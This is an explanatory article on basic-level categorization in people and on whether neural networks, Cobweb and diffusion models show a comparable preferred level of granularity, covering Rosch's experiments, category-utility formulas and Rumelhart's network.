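# Basic-level categories and the granularity of concepts in neural networks

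## What the basic level is in human categorization

The basic level is the level of generality at which people most readily name and recognize everyday things. Someone who meets a collie in the street will usually call it a dog. "Animal" would be just as true and "collie" more exact, but either word sounds a little odd unless the situation calls for it. The psychologist Roger Brown asked in 1958 how people settle on one name when so many fit, and in the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues at Berkeley developed a theory of categories, supported by many experiments, that answers his question. Researchers now ask whether any level has a special place in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn to classify images or produce text by adjusting many numerical weights in response to examples. A network can learn that one photograph shows an animal, a dog and a collie without any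 of those levels necessarily being special in the network.

A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each category is a kind of the one above it. In the taxonomy that runs animal, dog, collie, psychologists call animal the superordinate level, dog the basic level and collie the subordinate level. Real taxonomies have more levels. In *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*, a set of lecture slides, Lake gives one that runs from object through living thing, animal, mammal, ungulate, bovine, cow and Holstein Friesian to a particular cow named Betsy. Lake calls the level people prefer basic, everything above it superordinate and everything below it subordinate. Researchers therefore have to find the basic level by measuring what people do, rather than by taking the middle level, and different measurements sometimes identify different levels.

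### The experiments of 1976

The attributes of real things tend to occur in bundles, an observation that Tversky and Hemenway credit to a 1975 study by Rosch and Mervis. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than a creature with fur. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued against the view, then common in psychology and anthropology, that the world is a continuum which people divide however their language teaches them to. People face two pressures when they sort things into categories. Narrow categories allow more predictions, since someone who knows that an animal is a collie can guess its coat and the shape of its muzzle. Broad categories save effort because they ignore differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is the compromise between these pressures,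 the most general level at which categories still follow the bundles of attributes.

In an experiment to find where attributes cluster, 200 students listed attributes for object names from nine taxonomies of common things, including furniture, tools, trees and birds. Each student saw names from only one level and had less than two minutes per name to write down every attribute they could think of. Twenty students worked on each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Chair, table and lamp received about three times as many attributes as furniture. More specific names, such as kitchen chair and floor lamp, added only a few, almost all of them adjectives. Because lists written from memory might reflect how people store words, two other participants each looked at 20 real or pictured examples of nine categories. Both reported every attribute on the students' lists,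 as corrected by a panel of judges.

The same pattern held for movement. Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when they use an object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four people mentioned the same motion of the same body part at the same point in the action. People sit down on most chairs in much the same way, but almost no movements are common to all furniture, and a kitchen chair requires none that other chairs don't.

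Both of these measures depend on what people write down. For shape, the researchers wanted a measure without words. They chose 16 basic categories, including dog, cat, chair and car, drew four photographs of each at random from a large pool, traced the outlines and scaled them to equal size. Then they laid one outline over another and computed

overlap = (area inside both outlines) ÷ (area inside only one of them).

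In 15 of the 16 basic categories, members' outlines overlapped more with one another than with those of other things in the same superordinate category. Dogs, for example, overlapped more with other dogs than with butterflies. Members of subordinate categories such as sports cars overlapped slightly more still, but this gain was always smaller than the gain from superordinate to basic. The team also averaged pairs of outlines and asked students to identify the results. When both outlines came from one basic category, students picked the right superordinate category out of eight for 27 of the 32 drawings and named the basic category for 25. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students picked the right superordinate category for 11 of 32, and they did no better than chance when they could not recognize either original object.

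These four experiments concern the structure of the categories, and the other eight concern how people use them. In the naming experiment, students wrote the names of pictured objects in packets of three kinds. One packet held a single item from each superordinate category, so "furniture" would have been enough to tell the chair from everything else. Another held one item from each basic category. The third held all 54 pictures, two for every basic category, so only a subordinate name would have told the two chairs apart. With all three kinds of packet, the students gave basic-level names at least 530 times out of 540. Neither ignorance of the other names nor word frequency explains this. Students from the same pool made no errors with superordinate names and few with subordinate ones, and in nine of the 15 cases that the researchers could check, the superordinate word was more common in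 written English than the basic-level word.

In the speed experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed one key if the name fitted and another if it did not. Each student heard names at only one level: superordinate, basic or subordinate, with fifteen students per level. All the objects were man-made things or fruit. Students who heard basic names responded 56 milliseconds faster than those who heard superordinate names and more than 112 milliseconds faster than those who heard subordinate names.

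The following figures come from these experiments by Rosch and colleagues, and from a small study of American Sign Language. In that study, the researchers asked four fluent signers which of the object names have a fixed sign.

| Measure | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attributes, furniture taxonomy | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Shared movements, furniture taxonomy | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
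| Names given to pictures, all 54 in one packet | 1 | 530 | 5 |
| Time to confirm a correct name (ms) | 591 | 535 | 659 |
| Man-made objects and fruit with a fixed sign | 33% | 90% | 8% |

The last evidence came from children. Three-year-olds saw three pictures at a time and pointed to the two that were the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as two cats shown with a car, but only 55% of the time when the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as two different vehicles shown with an animal. Guessing would give 33%. Four-year-olds were right 96% of the time on the superordinate sets. In a harder task, children sorted 16 pictures into four groups. All but one child in kindergarten and all but one in first grade sorted correctly when the groups were basic categories, but only half did when the groups were superordinate. Language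 alone cannot explain these results, since the three-year-olds could name only 65% of the basic-level pairs they had matched almost without error.

However, the odd picture in the basic-level trials always came from another superordinate category, so no child had to separate two cats from a dog. The experiment shows that children easily group things that look alike and share a basic category, but not that they distinguish cats from dogs before they distinguish animals from vehicles.

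### Four kinds of privilege

A level of a taxonomy can be privileged in at least four senses. It may be the level people use to name things when free to choose, the level at which they recognize things fastest, or the level they learn first. Its categories may also be the most informative, meaning that knowing an object's category reveals a lot about it and distinguishes it from objects in neighboring categories. In the 1976 experiments, all four criteria picked out the same level, so it was natural to treat the basic level as a single thing with a single cause. Later work has left the naming results largely unchanged, but the results on recognition speed and order of learning look quite different now.

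The basic level strikes the best balance between having many attributes per category and sharing few of them with neighboring categories. In the original data, attribute counts rise slightly at the subordinate level, so "collie" tells a listener more than "dog" does, but collies share most of their attributes with other dogs. Animals, at the superordinate level, have few attributes in common. Psychologists later formalized such a balance as category utility, which scores how much knowing an item's category improves guesses about its features. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) cites studies in which people's understanding of a concept converged most at the basic level. Their definitions agreed more there than for superordinate concepts, and the features they listed agreed more there than at either of the other levels.

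### Does the eye find the animal before the dog?

Experiments with very briefly flashed pictures challenged the speed result. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) showed people photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds each. In one block they lifted a finger from a button whenever the scene contained an animal, and in another whenever it contained a dog. A second group did the same for animals and birds. The first group took an average of 386 milliseconds to respond to an animal and 452 to a dog, and the second took 394 for an animal and 434 for a bird. The researchers rotated the pictures across participants, so the same dog photographs appeared in both tasks and easier images could not explain the difference.

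Other laboratories have also found that reversal of the 1976 ordering. Praß, Grimsen and colleagues (2013), in *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization*, showed 16 people pictures for 30 milliseconds and had them choose between two categories: animal or vehicle, then dog or cat and car or bus, then pairs such as German shepherd or St. Bernard. Averaged over all conditions, responses took about 472 milliseconds at the superordinate level, 506 at the basic level and 560 at the subordinate level. Accuracy fell in the same order, from 94% to 92% to 85%. Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans (2016), in *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization*, measured accuracy instead of speed in 136 students, and covered each picture with a scrambled pattern after 16 to 80 milliseconds to cut off further processing. Accuracy remained higher for superordinate categories throughout.

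People may recognize broad categories faster than narrow ones partly because broad distinctions depend less on fine visual detail. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, filtered photographs to leave only coarse structure or only fine detail. People could still tell an animal from a car in the blurred versions, but they did worse at telling birds from other animals, and ducks from pigeons. Two computer models of vision showed a similar loss of accuracy on the same task. The visual system seems to process coarse structure before fine detail, so a decision that needs only coarse structure can finish early.

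In a second experiment, Macé and colleagues kept the task of spotting dogs and changed only the pictures without dogs. Responses took 478 milliseconds when all of those pictures showed other animals, 459 when half did, and 391 when none did, which was about the same as for spotting animals in general. So the extra time at the basic level went largely to ruling out animals such as foxes, cats and bears. The contrast set, meaning the examples outside a category against which someone tests its label, mattered at least as much here as the level did. The contrast set also changed with the level in the study by Praß and colleagues. Animals differ from vehicles far more than dogs differ from cats, so participants faced a harder visual discrimination each time the level went down.

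Contrast does not explain the older result, though. All the false names in the 1976 experiment came from other superordinate categories, so a student who saw a chair never had to decide whether it was a table. If contrast were the cause, "chair" should have been no faster than "furniture", but it was faster. The use of words in these tasks is a likelier explanation. Macé and colleagues note that nearly all the tasks with a basic-level advantage require people to connect a picture with a word, and "dog" is the word people most often use for a dog. Consistent with this, Rosch and colleagues had found that when people heard a basic name before judging whether two photographs were identical, their "same" responses sped up from 601 to 554 milliseconds. A superordinate name gave no help, because "furniture", unlike "chair", does not let a person prepare for a shape.

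The psychologists Michael Mack and Thomas Palmeri have argued that people may respond faster to "animal" than to "dog" without the brain registering an animal first. A response time measures when a person has enough evidence to act. If evidence for both categories starts to build up at the same moment but "animal" needs less of it, the animal response will come sooner even though neither category was processed first. In 2015, according to Vanmarcke and colleagues, Palmeri and Mack also found that the superordinate advantage disappeared when the target category changed every few trials instead of staying the same for a long block. This is evidence against a fixed order of stages in the visual system, which should not depend on how an experimenter arranges the trials.

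Defenders of the rapid experiments can reply that short displays don't explain their results, since Ashtiani and colleagues cite work in which the superordinate advantage survived display times from 25 to 500 milliseconds. That answers the objection about short displays, but not the one based on the finding about changing targets. The rapid experiments do rule out fairly well the strict version of the older theory, on which a person recognizes the dog and then infers that it must be an animal. People who can report the animal before they can reliably report the dog are not making that inference. The parallel distributed processing account, which Macé and colleagues favor, is consistent with both sets of data. On this account, activity that represents "animal" starts to rise earlier, but activity for "bird" then rises more steeply, because birds resemble each other and whatever holds for one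 generalizes easily to the next. The general category is therefore ahead when people make a hurried decision, but the basic one has overtaken it by the time they choose a name without hurrying.

### What children learn first

The order of learning also depends on whether children are learning words or distinctions. Basic-level words come first. Rosch and colleagues examined transcripts of the earliest recorded speech of one child, Sarah, and found that her words for things in their taxonomies were almost all basic-level. They also had thirty three-year-olds name nine pictures each. Of the 270 names, 269 were basic-level, including mistakes such as calling grapes blueberries. This evidence is not independent of adult naming, because children hear the words that adults prefer. Rosch and colleagues acknowledged this but took it as support for their view.

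Before they talk, many infants seem to divide the world into categories broader than the basic level. In the usual test, an infant sees several examples of one category, then a new example beside something from a different category. Longer attention to the item from the different category suggests that the infant has noticed a boundary. *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels* (Taniguchi, Tanabe-Ishibashi and Itakura, 2020) reviews several such studies. Two-month-olds separated mammals from furniture but not cats from elephants. Infants of 7 to 11 months separated animals from vehicles, and cars from airplanes and motorcycles, but not dogs from fish and rabbits. There are exceptions. In one study, infants of three and four months could already separate artifacts at both the superordinate and basic levels. The paper's own experiment,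 which used 3D-printed models in a single plain texture, found a clear preference for the new category at seven months but no steady growth with age. It did not test the basic level.

Infants who fail to react in these tests may still see the difference. Vanmarcke and colleagues describe imitation games in which infants watched an experimenter act out a small story with a toy animal. When the infants then chose an animal themselves, they preferred the same kind, even though they handled animals in general as one class. They could tell the animals apart but did not yet treat the difference as important. Neural networks also often learn broad classes first, which has made them popular models of this stage of childhood.

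### What moves the basic level

Even for naming, the basic level depends as much on the particular people as on the taxonomy. Based on anthropological work on plant names, Rosch and colleagues expected maple, oak, trout and eagle to be basic, with tree, fish and bird one level above. But for their students, tree, fish and bird followed the same pattern as chair in the attribute lists, movements and names. In the judges' corrected lists, bird had 14 attributes, while cardinal, eagle and sparrow averaged only 16.

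University students in a city may know little about trees, and some of the evidence supports this explanation. Students confused oaks with maples and made errors with every fish. But the same students told the three birds apart without a mistake, and the separate groups who named the pictures still nearly always wrote "bird". For a subordinate category to become the default, a person evidently has to know and routinely use many attributes that set it apart, not just know its name. Rosch and colleagues also considered whether oaks and maples really do overlap in leaf, seed and outline when every variety is included. The anthropologist Brent Berlin answered that folk names for plants come from people who live in one ecological zone and may never encounter the varieties that make the two hard to distinguish.

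One participant in the 1976 study had been an airplane mechanic. He listed many more attributes for airplanes than the other students did, described different movements for the engines of different aircraft, and pictured planes from underneath. He still thought two small Cessnas were much alike, so there was a limit to how finely his knowledge divided the category. He could also take an ordinary traveler's perspective and describe a plane in general. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested the effect of expertise systematically. Within their own field, experts distinguished subordinate categories as sharply as basic ones, used subordinate names as often, and recognized objects equally fast at both levels. A dog expert, for example, can identify an animal as a collie as quickly as a dog. The basic level keeps its advantages for experts, but the subordinate level shares them.

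Individual objects can depart from the pattern too. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) and Murphy and Brownell (1985) studied atypical members of basic categories. In the standard example, repeated by Macé and colleagues, people identify a sparrow first as a bird, but they identify a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird because it looks so little like a typical bird. This led to the term "entry level" for the level at which a person first identifies a particular object. For most objects the entry level is the basic level, but for penguins it is below the basic level. Murphy and Brownell proposed that all the levels become active together and that people usually identify objects at the basic level first because basic categories are both distinctive and informative. Penguins fit that description better than most subordinate categories, since few other birds look like them.

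All of these effects follow from a point Rosch and colleagues made about their own theory. The bundles of attributes exist in the world, and people cannot invent them but can overlook or exaggerate them. Which attributes are available depends on the perceiver. A dog, for example, presumably sorts the world partly by smell, in ways not found in any human taxonomy. A basic level therefore depends on both the objects and the perceiver, and a perceiver with different senses and training may have a different one.

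### Networks, representations and explanations

When a neural network receives a photograph of a collie, its internal units become active to different degrees. The list of those activity values, a vector, is the network's representation of the photograph, and the network treats inputs with similar vectors as similar. Networks represent text the same way. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people for short definitions of various concepts and had a network convert each definition into a vector. The vectors grouped correctly by concept, even though the researchers had left out the word each person was defining. Durstewitz and Buehler point out that the meaning lies in the distances between vectors, and that no single number in a vector has a readable meaning. In a network that works well, the vectors for collies may form a cluster inside a larger cluster for dogs, which sits inside a still larger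 one for animals, but the geometry doesn't attach a word to any of these clusters.

A concept-based explanation accounts for a network's output using named human concepts instead of pixels or individual weights, so that a person can check whether the network relied on something sensible. Suppose one internal unit becomes strongly active for a photograph of a collie, and a researcher wants to say what the unit detects. "Animal", "dog" and "collie" are all true of the photograph, but they differ in granularity, meaning how general or specific they are, and one photograph cannot show which label fits the unit. People face the same problem when they learn a new word. In an experiment reproduced in Lake's slides, adults who saw a single object with an unfamiliar name extended the name to roughly the basic level, while adults who saw three Dalmatians with one name applied it only to Dalmatians.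 A researcher who labels the unit "dog" after seeing one collie is following the same habit, but the unit may respond to every furry animal or only to collies. To find out, the researcher has to test it on terriers, wolves and cats. Readers given too general a label will expect the unit to respond to animals that don't activate it, and readers given too specific a label will be surprised when a wolf does.

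## Formulas that pick out one level of a taxonomy

Psychologists have tried to write formulas for the balance between having many attributes and sharing few of them with other categories, so that they could calculate the basic level from a table of features without asking people to name objects. Researchers could then apply the same formulas to a neural network that has no words. Most of these formulas measure how informative a category is. Researchers usually test a formula by checking whether the level with the best score is also the level at which people recognize objects fastest.

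### Cue validity and Jones's product

Cue validity, written P(c|f), is the probability that a thing belongs to category c given that it has feature f. In 1976 Rosch and colleagues claimed that basic categories have the highest cue validity in a taxonomy. The psychologist Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that this cannot be right, as Corter and Gluck (1992) explain in *Explaining Basic Categories*. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same is true of every other feature, so no category can have higher cue validity than a broader one that contains it.

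A small invented taxonomy illustrates the problem numerically. It contains eight equally common kinds of thing. Collies and terriers are dogs, Siamese and Persians are cats, sports cars and hatchbacks are cars, and school buses and double-deckers are buses. Dogs and cats are animals, while cars and buses are vehicles. Each superordinate category has one feature that all its members have and nothing else does. Each basic category has four such features, and each kind has one. A collie therefore has six of the taxonomy's 26 features: one shared by all animals, four shared by all dogs, and one of its own.

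Thirteen features occur among animals and not among vehicles. Each is a perfect cue for "animal", so the cue validities for that category add up to 13. The sum for "dog" is 6.5, because six features occur only in dogs, and half of the things with the feature all animals share are dogs. The sum for "collie" is 3.25.

The 1976 claim would hold if a feature counted only when every member of the category had it. The sums would be 1 for animals, 4.5 for dogs and 3.25 for collies. This may be closer to what Rosch and colleagues meant, since people who list the attributes of furniture leave out the ones that only chairs have. But which level has the highest sum would then depend on how widespread a feature must be to count, and the definition of cue validity doesn't specify that.

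The reverse probability, P(f|c), is called category validity. It measures how reliably someone can infer a feature from a category. It has the opposite fault, because its average over all the features found in a category usually rises as categories get narrower. Collies vary less than dogs, and dogs vary less than animals. In the example, the average is 0.46 for animals, 0.86 for dogs and 1 for collies.

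In 1983 the psychologist G. V. Jones proposed multiplying the probability that a member of a category has a feature by the probability that something with the feature belongs to the category. The product is high only if most members have the feature and few other things do. Jones assigned each feature to the category with the highest product on the path from general to specific. The basic level is the category with the most features assigned to it. On the path from animal to collie, "dog" gets four of the collie's six features, while "animal" and "collie" get one each, so the method correctly picks "dog". Corter and Gluck objected that the theory doesn't explain why the two probabilities should be multiplied rather than combined in some other way, or why a feature should count for only one category.

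### Category utility

In their 1985 conference paper *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, Gluck and Corter started from what people use categories for. They imagined a game in which one person guesses the features of an unseen item, first with no information and then after hearing its category. A category is useful if hearing it improves the guesses.

Corter and Gluck give an example about newspapers. Suppose 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover. They assume that the guesser matches these odds, as people tend to do in experiments, and says "picture" 60% of the time. The guesser will then correctly say "picture" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of newspapers. Among tabloids 90% have a picture, so once the guesser knows that a paper is a tabloid, the figure rises to 81%. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the expected gain is 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 0.15. Black ink adds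 nothing to the score, because all newspapers have it. Adding up such gains over all features gives the category utility of a category:

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the share of all items that belong to the category, P(f) is the share that have the feature, and the sum runs over every feature in the taxonomy. Gluck and Corter report that other guessing strategies hardly change the ranking of categories, as long as the guesser does best when a feature is certain and worst when all possibilities are equally likely.

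In the eight-kind example, the squares of the overall feature frequencies add up to 1.625. A dog is certain to have the animal feature and the four dog features, which contribute 1 each. It has a one-half probability of having the collie feature and the same probability of having the terrier feature, so these contribute 0.25 each. The total is 5.5, a gain of 3.875. A quarter of all things in the example are dogs, so the category utility of "dog" is 3.875 / 4, or about 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.81 for "animal" and 0.55 for "collie", so category utility is highest at the basic level.

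| Score in the eight-kind example | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cue validity | 13 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| Features assigned by Jones's method | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Category utility of one category | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Category utility summed over the whole level | 1.63 | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| Mutual information between item and category, in bits | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fourth row shows that the peak at the basic level appears only after dividing by the number of categories. The taxonomy has two superordinate categories, four basic ones and eight kinds. If someone always hears which category an item belongs to, the total gain at each level is the sum over that level's categories, and this sum keeps rising toward the bottom of the taxonomy. In the formula for a single category, P(c) has the same effect as this division, since each of eight equally common kinds covers only an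 eighth of all items.

Mutual information behaves the same way. It measures how much a person's uncertainty about one thing falls, on average, when they learn another. Someone who has no idea which of the eight kinds an item belongs to has three bits of uncertainty and would need three yes-or-no questions to find out. Hearing "animal" removes one bit, "dog" two and "collie" all three. Splitting a category can never lower the mutual information, because anyone who knows that an item is a collie also knows it is a dog. Scoring each feature separately and adding up the information, as Gluck and Corter did in one version of their measure, gives 8.1 bits for the level of "animal", 17.3 for "dog" and 19.3 for "collie". Dividing by the number of categories at each level gives 4.0, 4.3 and 2.4, so the basic level again scores highest.

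So informativeness alone does not pick out a middle level; there must also be a penalty that grows with the number of categories. Such a penalty is plausible because people have to learn and remember each category, but the guessing game does not determine how large it should be. Dividing by the number of categories penalizes extra categories heavily. In the eight-kind example, each kind would need at least 29 features of its own before category utility peaked at the subordinate level, whereas the peak would move to the superordinate level if each superordinate had three features instead of one. Such a heavy penalty fits poorly with the fact that dog experts recognize collies as quickly as dogs, unless experts know a very large number of features or give some features much more weight than others. Corter and Gluck acknowledge that their formula weights all features equally and say that adding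 weights would be straightforward.

### Tests against human performance

Corter and Gluck tested the formula on feature lists that Tversky and Hemenway had published for three of the 1976 taxonomies. The average category utility was 1.54 for basic categories of furniture and 0.84 for subordinate ones, and the results for fruit and musical instruments were similar. All nine basic categories scored higher than the categories above and below them. But the superordinate categories could only score zero, because the calculation covered one taxonomy at a time. Within a single taxonomy, the superordinate label applies to every item, so it doesn't help predict an item's features.

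To make the comparison fairer, Corter and Gluck added an imaginary second superordinate category with a matching structure and no features in common with the first. Category utility then identified only five of the nine basic categories, missing drums and all three fruits. When they assumed that the imaginary category shared two features with fruit, "apple" and "peach" again scored highest. The formula's results depend on the contrast set, as did those of the people who searched for dogs among other animals.

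In the same tests, Jones's method put the superordinate level first every time. This is partly because Corter and Gluck credited a feature to "fruit" even when the item in question lacked it. For a grape, for example, they counted an apple's core in favor of "fruit". This gave "fruit" 18.3 features on average, against 5.3 for the basic categories. Recounting their table with only the features each item has lowers the averages to 4.5 and 4.0, so "fruit" still ranks first, but narrowly.

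Invented categories allow a cleaner test, since experimenters control the features and participants have no prior experience with the names. In 1982, Murphy and Smith taught people a three-level taxonomy of 16 imaginary tools. People took 678 milliseconds to confirm a name at the middle level, 723 at the bottom and 879 at the top. Category utility was highest at the middle level (0.47) and almost the same at the other two (0.30 and 0.31), although people were 156 milliseconds faster at the bottom than at the top.

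In 1983, Hoffmann and Ziessler built three taxonomies from simple drawings, arranging the features so that a different level should be basic in each. People recognized items fastest at the top level of one taxonomy, the middle of another and the bottom of the third. Category utility predicted the fastest level in two of the taxonomies and scored the top and middle levels equally in the other. A version that also counts what people learn from hearing that an item is *not* in a category broke the tie correctly. These results are good evidence that the distribution of features can make any level the fastest to recognize, even without the effects of word length or childhood learning.

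### A rival based on the number of checks

*The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2000) describes a measure called SLIP ("strategy length and internal practicability"), which is based on how much work it takes to confirm that an item belongs to a category, rather than on what the category reveals about the item. Strategy length is the smallest number of features a person must check. To find a pink Porsche in a parking lot that also holds a pink Toyota and a lime Porsche, someone has to check both color and shape. Internal practicability is how easy each check is. It rises when any of several features would suffice and falls when the feature could be in several places.

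In SLIP, attention also sometimes wanders to a random feature. If all the checks are equally easy, the expected number of attempts is n/ψ, where n is the strategy length and ψ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the eight-kind example, one feature is enough at every level, but "dog" has four suitable features, while "animal" and "collie" have one each. If attention wanders half the time, SLIP predicts 1.2 attempts for "dog" and 1.7 for each of the others. The basic level therefore needs the fewest attempts, even though the formula has no penalty for the number of categories.

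Gosselin and Schyns tested SLIP on chains of simple three-dimensional shapes with two levels of categories. In one taxonomy, a single shape identified each general category and a pair of shapes identified each specific one. People took 896 milliseconds at the general level and 1,256 at the specific level. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, people took 1,240 milliseconds at the general level and 948 at the specific level. Category utility was higher for the general level both times. SLIP predicted the right pattern in all seven such comparisons, Jones's method in five and category utility in four.

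However, the task suited SLIP. Participants memorized each category as a list of shapes and picked out the right list again before every trial, so they were ready to check features one by one. People who recognize a dog in the street have no such list. The experiments still show that the most informative level and the quickest level to confirm can differ for the same objects.

### Cobweb builds a tree with category utility

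All of these measures need a taxonomy to begin with. The computer scientist Douglas Fisher used category utility to build one. Fisher (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, introduced Cobweb, a program that receives items one at a time, without labels, and sorts them into a tree. Each node of the tree is a category. It stores how many items it contains and how many of them have each feature, which is all that the formula requires. When a new item arrives, Cobweb goes through these steps:

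1. It adds the item to the counts at the root, the node that contains everything.
2. It tries four changes to the categories directly below. It can put the item into the category that fits best, create a new category for it, merge the two best-fitting categories and put the item there, or split the best-fitting category by replacing it with its own subcategories.
3. It calculates the average category utility after each change and keeps the change with the highest score. If there is a tie, it picks one at random, as MacLellan, Matsakis and Langley (2022) explain in *Efficient Induction of Language Models Via Probabilistic Concept Formation*.
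4. It moves down to the category that received the item and repeats the process. If that category held only one earlier item, Cobweb gives it two subcategories, one for the old item and one for the new.

Merging and splitting let the program undo early mistakes, which could arise if, for instance, the first ten items were all collies. In the eight-kind example, a tree with dogs, cats, cars and buses directly below the root has an average category utility of 0.97. Merging dogs and cats would lower the average to 0.92, and splitting dogs into collies and terriers would lower it to 0.80. Cobweb would therefore keep the four basic categories and form no category for animals.

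*A Computational Account of Basic Level and Typicality Effects* (Fisher, 1988) presents a model of memory that accounts for the basic-level advantage and for people's faster recognition of typical members. This is weaker evidence for category utility than an independent test would be, because psychologists designed the measure to explain the basic level. *Cobweb* (Lian, Varma and MacLellan, 2024) defines the basic level separately for each item, as the node with the highest category utility on the item's path through the tree. The basic level of an unusual item, such as a penguin, can therefore be at a different depth from that of its neighbors.

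Newer versions of Cobweb maximize mutual information and do not divide by the number of categories. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a smoothing setting that makes feature estimates less certain for categories with few examples. This presumably stops the program from giving every item its own category. The paper compares the program with human data that had no part in its design. In one older experiment, people learned to sort fictional characters into two clubs. They classified the most typical member of each club more accurately than less typical ones, even though they had not seen it during training. Cobweb reproduced this result, but the clubs had no levels above or below them, so the result is not evidence about a basic level. This version also makes predictions by combining up to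 100 nodes from different parts of the tree, rather than using a single level.

### A basic level in a diffusion model?

In September 2026, Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, from the same group, claimed in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* to have found a basic level in a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. To train one, engineers mix images with random noise, usually at 1,000 levels called timesteps, and the network learns to estimate the clean image. It can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

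The hierarchy comes from the different amounts of noise. Each training image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Noise spreads each point into a cloud, and where clouds overlap they form peaks of high density. With little noise, nearly every image has its own peak, but as the noise increases, the peaks of similar images merge, so that one peak may cover many handwritten sevens. From any point, the network can estimate which direction leads to higher density. Wang and colleagues used these estimates to find the peaks, which the network does not store. They added noise to a test image and moved it toward higher density in small steps until it settled on a peak, and they treated each peak as a category. By repeating this at higher noise levels, they obtained a path from narrow categories to broad ones.

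They then scored each category by its distinctiveness:

D(c) = average over members x of log [p(x|c) / p(x)]

The score compares how probable an image is within a category with how probable it is overall. The average score was highest near timestep 150 on both datasets. In a Cobweb tree trained on the same images, it was highest three levels below the root. Wang and colleagues call these peaks the basic level of each model.

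However, the formula alone does not produce a peak at the middle level. Distinctiveness averaged over all the categories at one level is the mutual information between items and categories, which cannot fall as categories get finer. In the eight-kind example it is 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the subordinate level would score highest. The diffusion model has a peak because Wang and colleagues scored it on images it had not seen in training. A category based on a few nearly identical sevens describes those sevens well, but it gives a low probability to a new seven with a slightly different slant. Broader categories are less precise but more reliable, and Wang and colleagues describe the peak as the best compromise between precision and reliability.

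That is arguably a better reason for a middle level than dividing by the number of categories, because people also have to predict what the next dog will be like from the dogs they have met. But it makes the peak depend on the number of training images. With more images, narrow categories should predict new images better, and the peak should move toward them. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different numbers of training images to show that the level reflects the structure of the categories and not the size of the dataset.

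The datasets are also poorly suited to questions about levels. MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains similar images of clothing. Each has ten classes, with no broader or narrower labels. The study includes no data on what people call the images or how quickly they recognize them, so the peaks can't be compared with a human basic level.

The number of categories at the peaks raises further doubt. On MNIST, the supposed basic level has 150 categories in the diffusion model and 93 in Cobweb, or roughly nine to fifteen for each digit. Most people would presumably call any handwritten seven "seven" rather than name a dozen ways of writing it. By that standard, both models peak below the human basic level. Wang and colleagues illustrate the level with ten examples, one per class, which makes it look closer to the ten digits than it is.

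The two models agree. Wang and colleagues paired each Cobweb category with the most similar categories from the diffusion model and compared the mix of digits or clothes in each pair. The difference averaged 0.45 on MNIST and 0.42 on Fashion-MNIST, on a scale where zero means identical mixes. Random pairs differed by 1.5 to 2.1. This is good evidence that both methods group similar-looking images together. It is weaker evidence that they find the basic level, since categories for different styles of seven would also match well.

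## The order in which networks learn general and specific categories

Neural networks tend to separate broad categories before narrow ones, usually starting with the most general, as infants seem to do before they talk. The classic demonstration uses a small network that the psychologist David Rumelhart designed around 1990. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland built a theory of human knowledge around this network and used it to explain why a learner that first tells animals from plants should still learn to say "bird" before "animal".

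### The Rumelhart network

Rumelhart wanted a network to learn the facts in a taxonomy that the psychologists Collins and Quillian had published in 1969. The taxonomy covers eight kinds of living thing: pines, oaks, roses, daisies, robins, canaries, sunfish and salmon. The network has one input unit for each kind and one for each relation, such as "can" or "has". When the units for "canary" and "can" are active, the network should activate the output units for grow, move, fly and sing.

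Two layers of units lie between input and output. The first receives signals only from the input units for kinds, so it represents a canary the same way whichever relation is given. The second combines that representation with the relation. The input units don't indicate which kinds are similar, because a robin's unit is no more like a canary's than like a rose's. The network can therefore come to represent the two birds alike only by learning to predict similar properties for them.

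In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2007) stopped training at several points and examined these representations. After 50 epochs (passes through all the examples), the eight patterns were almost the same. After 100, plants had separated from animals, but the oak was still closer to the rose than to the pine. By 150 epochs, birds had separated from fish and trees from flowers. The individual kinds separated last. Rogers and McClelland call this progressive differentiation.

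One explanation for why networks learn general categories before specific ones is that a network at first represents all animals alike, so whatever it learns about the canary also changes its predictions for the salmon. Training on different animals reinforces "can move", which they share, but the next salmon example reverses the adjustment the network made when it learned that the canary can sing. As a result, the network learns shared properties quickly, while its adjustments for properties specific to one animal mostly cancel out.

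The network's representations change in response to errors that travel back from the output units. These error signals are strong only along connections that are already useful. Once the network has begun to predict "can move" for animals, that property influences the canary's representation much more than "can fly" or "can sing" does. Signals from properties such as wings and gills are weaker and accumulate slowly, so they distinguish birds from fish only after plants and animals are well separated.

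### Why "bird" comes before "animal"

Children do the reverse when they learn words, learning basic-level names before more general ones. One likely reason is that they hear basic-level names most often. But in *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland show that basic-level names have an advantage even when all names are equally common.

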